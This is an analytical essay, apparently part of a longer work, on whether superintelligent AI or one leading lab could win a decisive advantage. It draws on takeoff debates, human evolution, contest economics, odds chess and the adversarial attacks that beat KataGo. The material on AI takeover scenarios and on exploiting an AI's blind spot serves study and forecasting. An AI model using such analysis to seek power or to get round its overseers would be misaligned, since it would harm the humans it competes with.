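He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by several orders of magnitude. At 2 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold increase, or three orders of magnitude, takes almost 350 years. Even doubling every two years, it takes 20 years. Advocates usually expect faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

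Thorstad first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is possible does not provide that evidence. Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model of the trend predicted an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

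Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easier ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because firms spent far more on research. He accepts that AI researchers would cope better than human ones with the growing amount of knowledge, but he says the difficulty comes mostly from the problems themselves and would remain whoever worked on them.

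His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process became instantaneous and the last tenth ran at its old speed, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Improving AI involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity as well as writing better programs, and one step that is hard to speed up can delay all the others.

The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around each of these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look.

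Finally, he argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The linear gains that Yudkowsky noted in chess also appear in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

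Thorstad uses these points against a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as the systems get better. But the effort going into chip research rose enormously. Thorstad argues that once this rise is counted, the record points to rising recalcitrance, and the formula no longer produces an intelligence explosion.

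Thorstad makes a related objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who differed fairly little from an average person in design ability but designed a computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing machines.

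All this makes a thousandfold leap within months look much less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a decisive lead, which might need only a modest advantage in ability. Linear gains can also matter more than they appear to. In chess, an extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad concludes that if superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete for power and governments have time to react, so anyone who still expects a single winner has to explain how one project would stay ahead for so long.

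### The strength of the feedback loop

Thorstad wrote before AI was doing much AI research, while Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had newer data. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

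Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor gives a rough idea of what that means. In the comparison, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k has to reach 1 for the process to sustain itself and is now between 0.1 and 0.2, an initial improvement of 100 units leads to only another 11 to 25 units over all later rounds combined. AI would be giving its developers real help, but the effect would soon fade without continued outside effort.

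The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's essay on his blog in September 2026 and returned to the subject in November. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, picks out four of Naam's arguments. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the one before. He also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and he saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

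Later evidence has weakened the last of these the most. In November 2026 METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because it relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and the company redacted the evidence METR found most useful. It still counts against Naam's claim, at least for one leading laboratory.

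Faster AI research does not show that the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive will double the pace of progress, but an explosion requires each gain to lead to another at least as large. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive. Progress can therefore speed up even as the problems get harder, as long as someone pays the rising cost.

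Patel argues that AIs will improve at AI research as suddenly as they did at mathematics, because in both fields they can check their results and practise thousands of times. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the comparison because they think much of research consists of deciding what is worth doing, and nobody can immediately mark those decisions as right or wrong. Naam himself says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

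Smith has come to doubt that AI safety should revolve around this argument, though almost every discussion he hears is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. When he introduced Naam's essay, he had already argued that AI is superhuman in many respects and will probably be strongly superhuman in most or all of them before long, with or without an explosion, and that by 2040 it "is going to look godlike". If so, people would end up far behind the machines even if Naam is right about the feedback loop, though later than they would in an explosion. But for competition among firms or states, the explosion matters more than Smith's argument implies, because two laboratories that take fifteen years to reach the same godlike AI have far more chances to copy each other than two that get there in a month.

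### Where the two versions part

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each of the usual claims about imminent superintelligence is about both the direction of change and its speed. Kapoor and colleagues now accept much of the direction but dispute the speed. Christiano accepts much of both, and mainly disputes that superintelligence would arrive without warning or leave one project in charge.

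Christiano and Narayanan disagree most sharply about human bottlenecks. Christiano expects AI to get factories, robots and power lines built somewhere even if many countries forbid it, and he expects other countries to follow because the results will be so valuable. Narayanan expects people to remain essential long after AI can do each separate task. Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan that, in ordinary business, institutions will hold back useful products for years, but unlike either of them, he expects that the decisive AI won't need anyone's permission.

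The two versions also give different reasons for expecting a leader's advantage to stay small. If everything moves slowly, a rival six months behind has not missed much. In Christiano's faster world, the same delay leaves the rival much further behind, so his argument depends on early investment to keep delays short. His version is therefore much closer to the conditions under which a large gap could open, and less would have to go wrong for it to fail.

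Slow progress does not guarantee that power will be widely shared, either. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) thinks that AI's contribution to its own development is real but will not produce a fast takeoff. He also sees two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones. A few firms could stay on top for decades by the familiar means of money and scale.

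World output should eventually help to decide between the fast and slow versions. Christiano told Yudkowsky he thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Such growth, if caused by AI, would be hard to reconcile with the view that organisations set the pace. Many years of astonishing AI models but ordinary economic growth would favour Kapoor and colleagues over Christiano, but would also match Yudkowsky's prediction.

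## What the rise of humans shows

Human rivals have always had similar minds, so evidence about a large gap in intelligence has to come from other species. Humans are usually compared with chimpanzees. The two lineages split only a few million years ago, and nearly 99 per cent of the DNA that lines up between them is identical. Yet people have walked on the Moon, and wild chimpanzees survive only where people leave them enough forest. Supporters of the discontinuity claim conclude that small changes in a mind can have very large effects on its power.

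We can learn about AI from the rise of humans only if human intelligence changed how species compete and the cause of our rise could happen again in machines. There is good evidence for the first condition, but the second is much more doubtful.

### The cognitive niche

In the arms races between predators and prey that Yudkowsky described, neither side usually gets far ahead, because both improve by the same slow process of natural selection. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans got out of these races by entering a "cognitive niche", a niche being the role a species has in its ecosystem. Humans get past other organisms' defences by reasoning about cause and effect and by working together, which they can do almost anywhere. Steven Pinker explains in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that this was such an advantage because people devise new attacks within their own lifetimes, while other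 species can evolve defences only over many generations.

As an example, Pinker describes how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live several feet underground in burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn old termite nests at one entrance, fan the smoke inside, seal the other entrances when smoke comes out of them, and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the tunnel. The others dug where they could hear the knot and found the armadillo immediately.

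The human advantage over another species depends on how fast that species reproduces, as well as on how clever people are. Suppose a group of hunters improves its traps once every 50 years, and a species of deer needs 200 generations of five years each to evolve an instinct for avoiding the first trap. The deer would take 1,000 years, and by then the hunters would have improved the trap twenty times. Bacteria that divide every half hour, however, get through 200 generations in about four days, which helps explain why they can keep up with human medicine.

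The cognitive niche is the best evidence that a capability gap can disable a force that used to restore balance. Evolutionary arms races had kept predators and prey closely matched for hundreds of millions of years, but they stopped doing so for many large animals when humans began to improve by a much faster process. However, mammoths never imitated humans, traded with them or formed alliances against them, so this case can't show that a large gap would disable those forces too.

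### What humans did to other animals

Large animals suffered first. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more in the late Quaternary, the period that includes the last ice age. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. Losses were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, heavier in northern Eurasia, heavier still in the Americas, and almost total in Australasia. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if African animals had evolved alongside human hunters, while animals elsewhere first met humans who were already skilled hunters.

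Scientists have argued for two centuries about whether humans or climate caused these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues blame humans. The extinctions happened at different times in different places, and the largest animals repeatedly disappeared after people arrived or became more numerous. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years fell so heavily on large species.

Other researchers disagree. Stewart, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 blamed mainly humans, 82 blamed mainly climate, and 71 blamed both. Ecologists tended to blame humans, specialists in the period's geology and climate tended to blame climate, and most archaeologists named no main cause. *Destructive by nature*, a 2025 essay, cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions. Counting papers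 can't settle who is right, but the split means that the extinctions on the continents can't be treated as a simple demonstration of human power.

The evidence from islands is much clearer, and almost all the island studies that Stewart and colleagues reviewed attribute the extinctions to people. New Zealand's moas, for example, which were giant flightless birds, outlived the ice age by thousands of years but disappeared soon after humans arrived.

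Present-day hunting and fishing provide another measure. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills each year. Fisheries typically take adult fish at 14 times the rate of other predators, according to *The human super predator revealed* (2015), a summary by Raincoast Conservation Foundation, which took part in the research. Hunters kill large carnivores at 9 times the rate of other predators, but they kill deer and other plant-eaters at about the same rate.

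The figure for fish is misleading, as the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn argues in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators*, because it compares humans with other predators one species at a time, and many of those species hardly eat the prey in question. Of the fifteen predators that feed on the round sardinella, nine take 1 per cent or less of the population each year, but the top three take 71, 44 and 40 per cent. Hilborn found that across 223 fish stocks, fishing killed about half as many adult fish as natural causes did, and most of the natural deaths were due to predators. Comparing humans with a single rival species makes sense when asking who wins a competition, but the fair rival is each fish's main predator, and humans do not always take more fish than that predator does.

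People stand out more clearly for the range of animals they can exploit. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, found that humans hunt, fish or collect about a third of some 47,000 vertebrate species, for food, pets, medicine and other uses. That is between 5 and 300 times as many species as each of 19 other wide-ranging predators eats in the same areas. Many fish swim in schools for protection from ordinary predators, but schooling makes them easier to catch with large nets. Humans have therefore become one of the most effective predators in the open ocean without evolving gills or fins.

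Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36 per cent of the total weight of the world's mammals, livestock and pets at 59 per cent, and wild mammals at 5 per cent. A hundred thousand years ago, wild mammals made up almost all of that weight.

Much of this change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domestic animals combined. The Weizmann Institute of Science reports that wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and their animals have grown to about 1.1 billion. The early figures for wild mammals rest on limited data, but even if they are far off, human dominance is hard to attribute to the brain alone, because people in 1850 had the same kind of brain as people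 today.

### Brains or culture

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's. If the extra neurons simply make people more intelligent in general, people should do better than apes at every kind of mental task.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school or learned to read. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward while its container moved, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze, or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

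On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. Chimpanzees did better than children at using the stick and at adding quantities, while children did better at judging causes before they acted. On the social tasks, children got about 74 per cent right, and both species of ape 33 to 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special talent for learning from one another, which they use to acquire everything else.

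The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average and much further along in their development, so it doesn't show that adult humans reason about objects no better than apes do. A human also ran every test, which may have helped the children with the social tasks. But if a larger brain improved all abilities equally, the children should have been ahead on the physical tasks as well.

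The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further in *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that without the knowledge they inherit from their culture, people would not be much more capable than other apes. Part of his evidence is that European explorers starved in places where local people had lived for generations, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the food there. He explains the rise of humans with a feedback loop. As groups accumulated useful knowledge, natural selection favoured individuals with larger brains who were better at learning it, and their descendants accumulated more. *The origins of human cumulative culture* likewise treats advanced human thinking as largely a result of selection for culture, and notes that other species have most of the supposedly unique human abilities to a lesser degree.

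Pinker's data on hunting fit this account. In hunter-gatherer societies, men eat more calories than they produce until about age 18, and their output doesn't peak until 32. Even with a fully human brain, a hunter needs many years of learning.

Critics of the cultural explanation reply that culture helps only a mind that can learn from it, so an ant colony would gain nothing from a library. Pinker also gives individual reasoning a larger role than Henrich does. The Yanomamö hunters had probably learned from their elders what the insects meant, but the man with the vine seems to have improvised. Pinker thinks that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more valuable. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of human power comes from brains rather than culture.

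The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If larger brains were enough to explain the rise of humans, a larger AI might suddenly outclass a smaller one in the same way. If humans rose because they began to accumulate culture, the important step may already have happened. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that language and accumulating technology took humans "from zero to one". AI can only improve on the physics that people already have, whereas chimpanzees have none. Vinding points out that early humans probably had about the same potential as people today, but needed thousands of years of culture to use it.

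He also argues that people would understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people, because people can reason about the physics and economics that would constrain any mind. This matters for competition because a rival has to understand what it wants to copy. But general principles may not be enough for that, just as knowing all the rules of chess isn't enough to tell what a grandmaster will play, or why.

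Vinding's argument is stronger against the idea that AI will repeat the step humans took than against the possibility of some other step. Such a step could be hard to foresee, since nobody before language could have described what language would make possible.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans pulled ahead abruptly, but thinks this happened because of what evolution was selecting for. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that the evolution of chimpanzees was not "primarily selecting for" technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Chimpanzees succeeded by finding food and mates and by getting on with other chimpanzees. Simple changes that would have made them much better at building a civilisation could therefore go unused for millions of years.

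He gives two reasons why evolution would miss such changes. It cannot select for an ability based on its value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual gains little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. If a simple change would make an AI much better at science, they have every reason to look for it immediately. Christiano therefore expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be worth a good deal of money, even though real chimpanzees can't do office work. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly concludes that if evolution had been selecting for human-style success, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

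Recent experience supports this part of Christiano's argument. Companies were already selling AI models in 2023, when even the best usually failed to multiply two four-digit numbers without a calculator.

In his reply, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks why other animals never developed much culture. Evolution may not have selected for it, as Christiano suggests. But culture may be of little use until an animal is good at other things, or it may depend on complicated abilities that take a long time to evolve. In either case, a lineage could improve steadily for a long time and then gain a great deal at once, even if evolution had selected for culture from the beginning. Ngo gave Christiano's explanation a 45 per cent chance of being the most important one.

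Ngo uses the accuracy with which animals copy one another to explain how culture could suddenly become useful. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes, on average, at about the tenth copy. At 95 per cent, it comes at about the twentieth. A small improvement in copying therefore doubles the time a skill survives, which gives others twice as long to improve it. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might spread through a species long before building a house could, so the total amount of culture might still grow gradually. Ngo agreed that this was a good point but thought that accuracy matters more when one skill builds on another.

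He also doubts that AI developers would avoid oversights like evolution's. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks, now the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers choose a system's general design and what to reward, but training determines most of the details, and developers don't fully understand the result. They might miss an important idea for years while their computers became more powerful. When somebody found it, that one idea could produce a very large jump in capability because of the extra computing power.

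Christiano accepts that large leaps can happen in neglected fields, so he and Ngo differ mainly over whether a rich and crowded industry could neglect a simple idea for long. The money in AI makes that less likely than it was in 1969. But if all the leading laboratories use similar methods and compete on similar tests, they could all miss the same thing. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He thought it would be more useful to compare Christiano's and Yudkowsky's scenarios with mainstream views than with each other, since even Christiano expects a much faster takeoff than people with mainstream views do.

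### If culture was the cause

AI systems learn from human writing, so they begin with knowledge that took people thousands of years to accumulate. If culture is what separated humans from chimpanzees, AI already has much of that benefit. A system slightly better than people at learning from others might then enter the economy like an exceptionally good employee. It would have no reason to build its own civilisation from nothing, as humans did.

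Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas. Pope observes that in most species, each generation learns an enormous amount and then loses it all when it dies, passing on only slight genetic changes. Humans could also pass on what they learned, which removed a severe bottleneck. AI developers already reuse their data, code and trained models to build the next system, so they have no comparable bottleneck to remove.

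However, the cultural explanation can also suggest a large gap. Humans pass on knowledge slowly and with mistakes, but one AI can share what it has learned with a million copies of itself almost perfectly. In Ngo's example, copying with 99.9 per cent accuracy would preserve a skill until about the thousandth copy. If better sharing raised humans above apes, still better sharing might raise AI systems above humans, even if no single system reasoned much better than a person. This becomes more plausible as AI systems learn from human knowledge and also add to it, for instance by proving new theorems.

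The cultural explanation supports a gap between AI and people better than it supports one between competing laboratories. Chimpanzees couldn't catch up with humans by learning from human writing, but a laboratory that has fallen behind can train its models on the same writing as the leader. It can also study the leader's products and hire its staff. For one laboratory to pull away as humans did, its AIs would have to build up a large body of knowledge that the laboratory kept secret or that its rivals' AIs couldn't use.

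### The limits of the comparison

The rise of humans is a single case, described by the winners. Other intelligent animals, such as octopuses, have not become dominant in the same way. Pinker lists several things that may have made intelligence worthwhile for our ancestors, including hands that could make tools, a diet that included meat, and life in groups. But large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous. Without the right body and way of life, these drawbacks might have outweighed the benefits of more intelligence. An AI might also need factories, money or people's cooperation before its intelligence gave it much power.

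Many species have also done well despite the gap. The late Quaternary extinctions hardly affected plants, insects and small animals. *Circling the drain* puts the known losses among vertebrates in a little over five centuries at just under 700 species, counting those that no longer live in the wild, though many others have probably disappeared without anyone noticing. According to Darimont and colleagues, human use threatens about 12 per cent of vertebrate species, a figure that excludes the harm from habitat destruction.

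Some animals recovered because people chose to let them. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800 per cent since the 1960s, as people became more tolerant of large animals. Others, such as cattle, multiplied because people found them useful. Cattle now make up 38 per cent of the weight of all mammals, slightly more than humans do, but their numbers have given them no power over how they live.

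Most of these species were never really our rivals. Our ancestors' closest competitors were other kinds of human, all now extinct for reasons scientists still dispute. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. If our ancestors did outcompete them, they may have done so by living in larger groups or sharing knowledge better, without any great advantage in individual intelligence.

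## How far greater ability decides a contest

If the Neanderthals lost to people who were no cleverer but lived in larger groups, group size mattered more than individual intelligence. To judge when a cleverer side would win despite having fewer people or resources, we need a way to weigh ability against both.

### The contest function

Economists who study conflict often use a formula that Gordon Tullock devised to describe firms lobbying for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it much more widely, to wars, lawsuits, elections and even quarrels between siblings. If two sides put efforts A and B into a contest, the first side's chance of winning is

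p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. A side that puts in twice as much as the other has a 59 per cent chance of winning if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1, and 94 per cent if m is 4. In the equations of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, the larger force always wins, which is what the formula gives as m approaches infinity.

Hirshleifer assumed that both sides use their resources equally well, but noted that a difference is easy to adjust for. If better planning makes each of a general's 1,000 soldiers as effective as three of the enemy's, the general will probably beat 2,000 enemy soldiers and lose to 5,000, whatever the value of m. The general's chance of beating the 2,000 is 55 per cent if m is 0.5 and 84 per cent if m is 4. How far ability decides a contest therefore depends on how much it multiplies a side's resources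 and on m, which measures how reliably the side with the advantage wins.

Under Tullock's formula, a side that puts in nothing loses everything, which Hirshleifer found unrealistic. Countries that surrender usually keep something, because a conqueror has to spend time and money to find and carry off the spoils. He proposed a second formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing but still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, found that when rational opponents compete under this formula, the result is peace, submission, insurgency or war.

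Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suits a battle on an open field where both sides know everything and nobody tires. The difference formula suits wars in which the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets exhausted or distracted. A far more able opponent might remove some of these protections, for example by finding every hiding place.

### When a balance becomes unstable

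In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer asked how long rivals can coexist with no authority above them when each divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. He concluded that the arrangement lasts only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, which requires a low m, and if everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into disorder or a hierarchy.

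A simpler model than his shows why m matters. Two rivals divide a fixed income each year according to the ratio formula, and each spends its whole share on the next year's fight. One starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.41 after a year and 1.19 after two, so they soon become almost equal. If m is 1, the ratio stays at 2. If m is 4, it rises to 16 after a year and 65,536 after two, and even a 10 per cent lead would grow to 446 to 1 after three years.

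In this model, the size of a lead has no effect on whether it grows. Even a huge lead shrinks if m is below 1, and even a tiny one becomes overwhelming if m is well above 1. This complicates the claim that a large enough capability gap by itself breaks the old pattern of competition. Its supporters must also argue that great ability makes contests more decisive, or lets one side win outright before the other can recover. Both are plausible, but nobody has measured m for a contest between a superintelligence and anyone else.

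Weaker rivals can also make up ground by trying harder. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer observed that poorer or smaller contestants often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. The richer side gains on the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough.

### Chess engines that give away pieces

It is hard to measure ability and resources separately in a war, but easy in chess, where the organisers can remove some of one side's pieces.

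Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings gives the score that the stronger one should expect, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player 100 points ahead should score 64 per cent, one 200 ahead 76 per cent, one 400 ahead 91 per cent, and one 800 ahead 99 per cent. This formula is Hirshleifer's difference formula with different constants, so m has no direct counterpart, but a gap in points can still be converted to odds.

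People have no realistic chance against the best chess engines without a handicap. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman and other enthusiasts have therefore been testing how large a handicap an engine can give and still win. At "knight odds", for example, the engine starts without one of its knights.

Grandmasters used to win comfortably when an engine gave them a knight. Naphthalin (2024), in *Leela vs GM David Navara*, lists four such matches between 2020 and 2022, with at least 15 minutes a side for each game. Versions of the engine Komodo lost all four. Another engine, Leela Chess Zero, lost its first such match to David Navara in March 2024. Its developers then trained a neural network for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the new version beat Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match. In December it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating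 was almost the same as Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

Two much stronger players, Fabiano Caruana (then ranked second in the world) and Hikaru Nakamura, did worse than Liang in very fast games. Kaufman reported Caruana's result in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and Nakamura's in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

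| Grandmaster, at knight odds | Date | Time for each player | Engine's score | Grandmaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | March 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 3 | 7 |
| Lenderman | 2024 | 15 minutes | 15 | 3 |
| Liang | December 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Benjamin | January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Caruana | January 2025 | 3 minutes | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Nakamura | 2025 | 3 minutes | 14 | 2 |

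(Players also gained a few seconds for each move, or 30 seconds in Benjamin's match.)

Benjamin was well past his peak and rated much lower than Caruana, but he had an hour for each game and won narrowly. The engine used very little of its time. Thinking longer can evidently make up for a good deal of missing ability when a player starts with an extra piece.

The handicaps have since grown. Nakamura asked for a rook instead of a knight and still lost, by 9.5 to 4.5. He drew a match in which the engine started without its queen, with even less time for each game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games at rook odds, in which the humans had 90 minutes each and the engine moved quickly. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. None of its opponents was a grandmaster, and their average rating was 2166, well below master level by international standards.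 Still, everyone who beat it scored at least 97 per cent on a computer's measure of accuracy, so even a player who starts a rook ahead has to play almost perfectly to win.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games at rook odds, where its engine starts without a rook, an even match would be against an opponent rated about 2400, the level of an International Master. At knight odds, it would be against a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600. In three-minute games at rook odds, the engine has won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The difference between fast and slow games is about 600 rating points.

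The most recent results come from March 2026, when the engine gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games. In the first 300 games, at three minutes a side, the engine scored over 86 per cent. The organisers then added one second per move, and grandmasters and International Masters played more than 400 further games. Only one player, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. He had lost on his first day, and said that his many earlier games against the version that starts without a queen had helped.

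### How the engine makes up the difference

The engine does this partly by playing moves that would be bad against a perfect opponent. Sadler, a grandmaster who has studied these games, explains that at such odds finding the best move matters less than keeping up the tension, sometimes by sacrificing another pawn or two. The engine also avoids exchanging pieces, which follows the logic of the ratio formula. Kaufman points out that having 8 units of material against 9 is better than 4 against 5, even though the shortage is one unit in both cases.

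An opponent who is content with a draw can be much harder to beat. Under Kaufman's post, an amateur with a modest online rating of 2082 posted three games in which he had an extra rook. He locked the pawns together so neither side could break through, then moved a knight or his king back and forth between two squares. The engine drew all three, one after 125 moves. Several players in the 2026 challenge also found draws fairly easy to get, but a draw didn't help them win the prize.

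The handicaps are also smaller than they seem. By the values that beginners learn, a full set of pieces other than the king is worth 39 points. An engine without a knight has 36, and one without its queen has 30. In the 2026 challenge the sides had 30 and 36. So the matches show that an enormous advantage in skill can make up for a shortage of roughly a tenth to a quarter, especially when there is little time to think, but not that it could make up for a shortage of 99 per cent. An engine left with only its king could never win, however well it played, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

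### Go programs with a blind spot

KataGo, a program for the board game Go, is far stronger than any human player. Some amateurs can beat it, although going by its ratings they should almost never win.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, reports that the attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo had enough time to play at a superhuman level. It was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it easily.

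The attacking program's best strategy against KataGo relies on a basic rule of Go, that a group of stones is captured if the opponent surrounds it completely. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who took part in the research, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

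The defences have helped less than one might expect. Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three of them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already trained it on many positions containing the ring trap, which protected it against the original attack, but a newly trained attacker won 91 per cent of its games against this version. The researchers repeatedly attacked and retrained another version, and a new attacker still won 81 per cent of the time. They also built a program on a different type of neural network, and their attack won 78 per cent of games against it. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same trap.

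An Elo gap therefore predicts results against ordinary opponents much better than against one who has looked for a particular weakness. That is encouraging for the weaker side in other contests, but a real opponent might not let attackers practise for as long as they like against an unchanging copy of it, as KataGo's attackers could. KataGo also couldn't learn from a defeat during a match, whereas a more general intelligence might notice after one loss that something was wrong. Chess engines exploit human weaknesses in much the same way when they set traps for grandmasters, so exploits help whichever side can find them faster.

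### Where skill stops helping

Some games leave little room for skill. Two sensible adults who play noughts and crosses will draw every time, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. Draughts leaves much more room for skill, but there is still a limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no opponent can beat a player who has learned to avoid every losing move.

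Chance can have the same effect. Someone who rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors will on average win half of the games that aren't ties, no matter how clever the opponent is. A good psychologist could beat someone who tries to be unpredictable without a die, because people fall into patterns.

Unlike noughts and crosses, war, business and politics have no known limit beyond which greater ability stops helping, but parts of them may have quite low limits. A general can't outguess an opponent about something neither has any information on, and a perfect negotiator gets nowhere with a person who refuses to talk. How much a superintelligence could gain from its extra ability depends on how many important contests can be played better than the best humans play them, and on whether its rivals can restrict the competition to those that can't.

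### Conquest by a few hundred men

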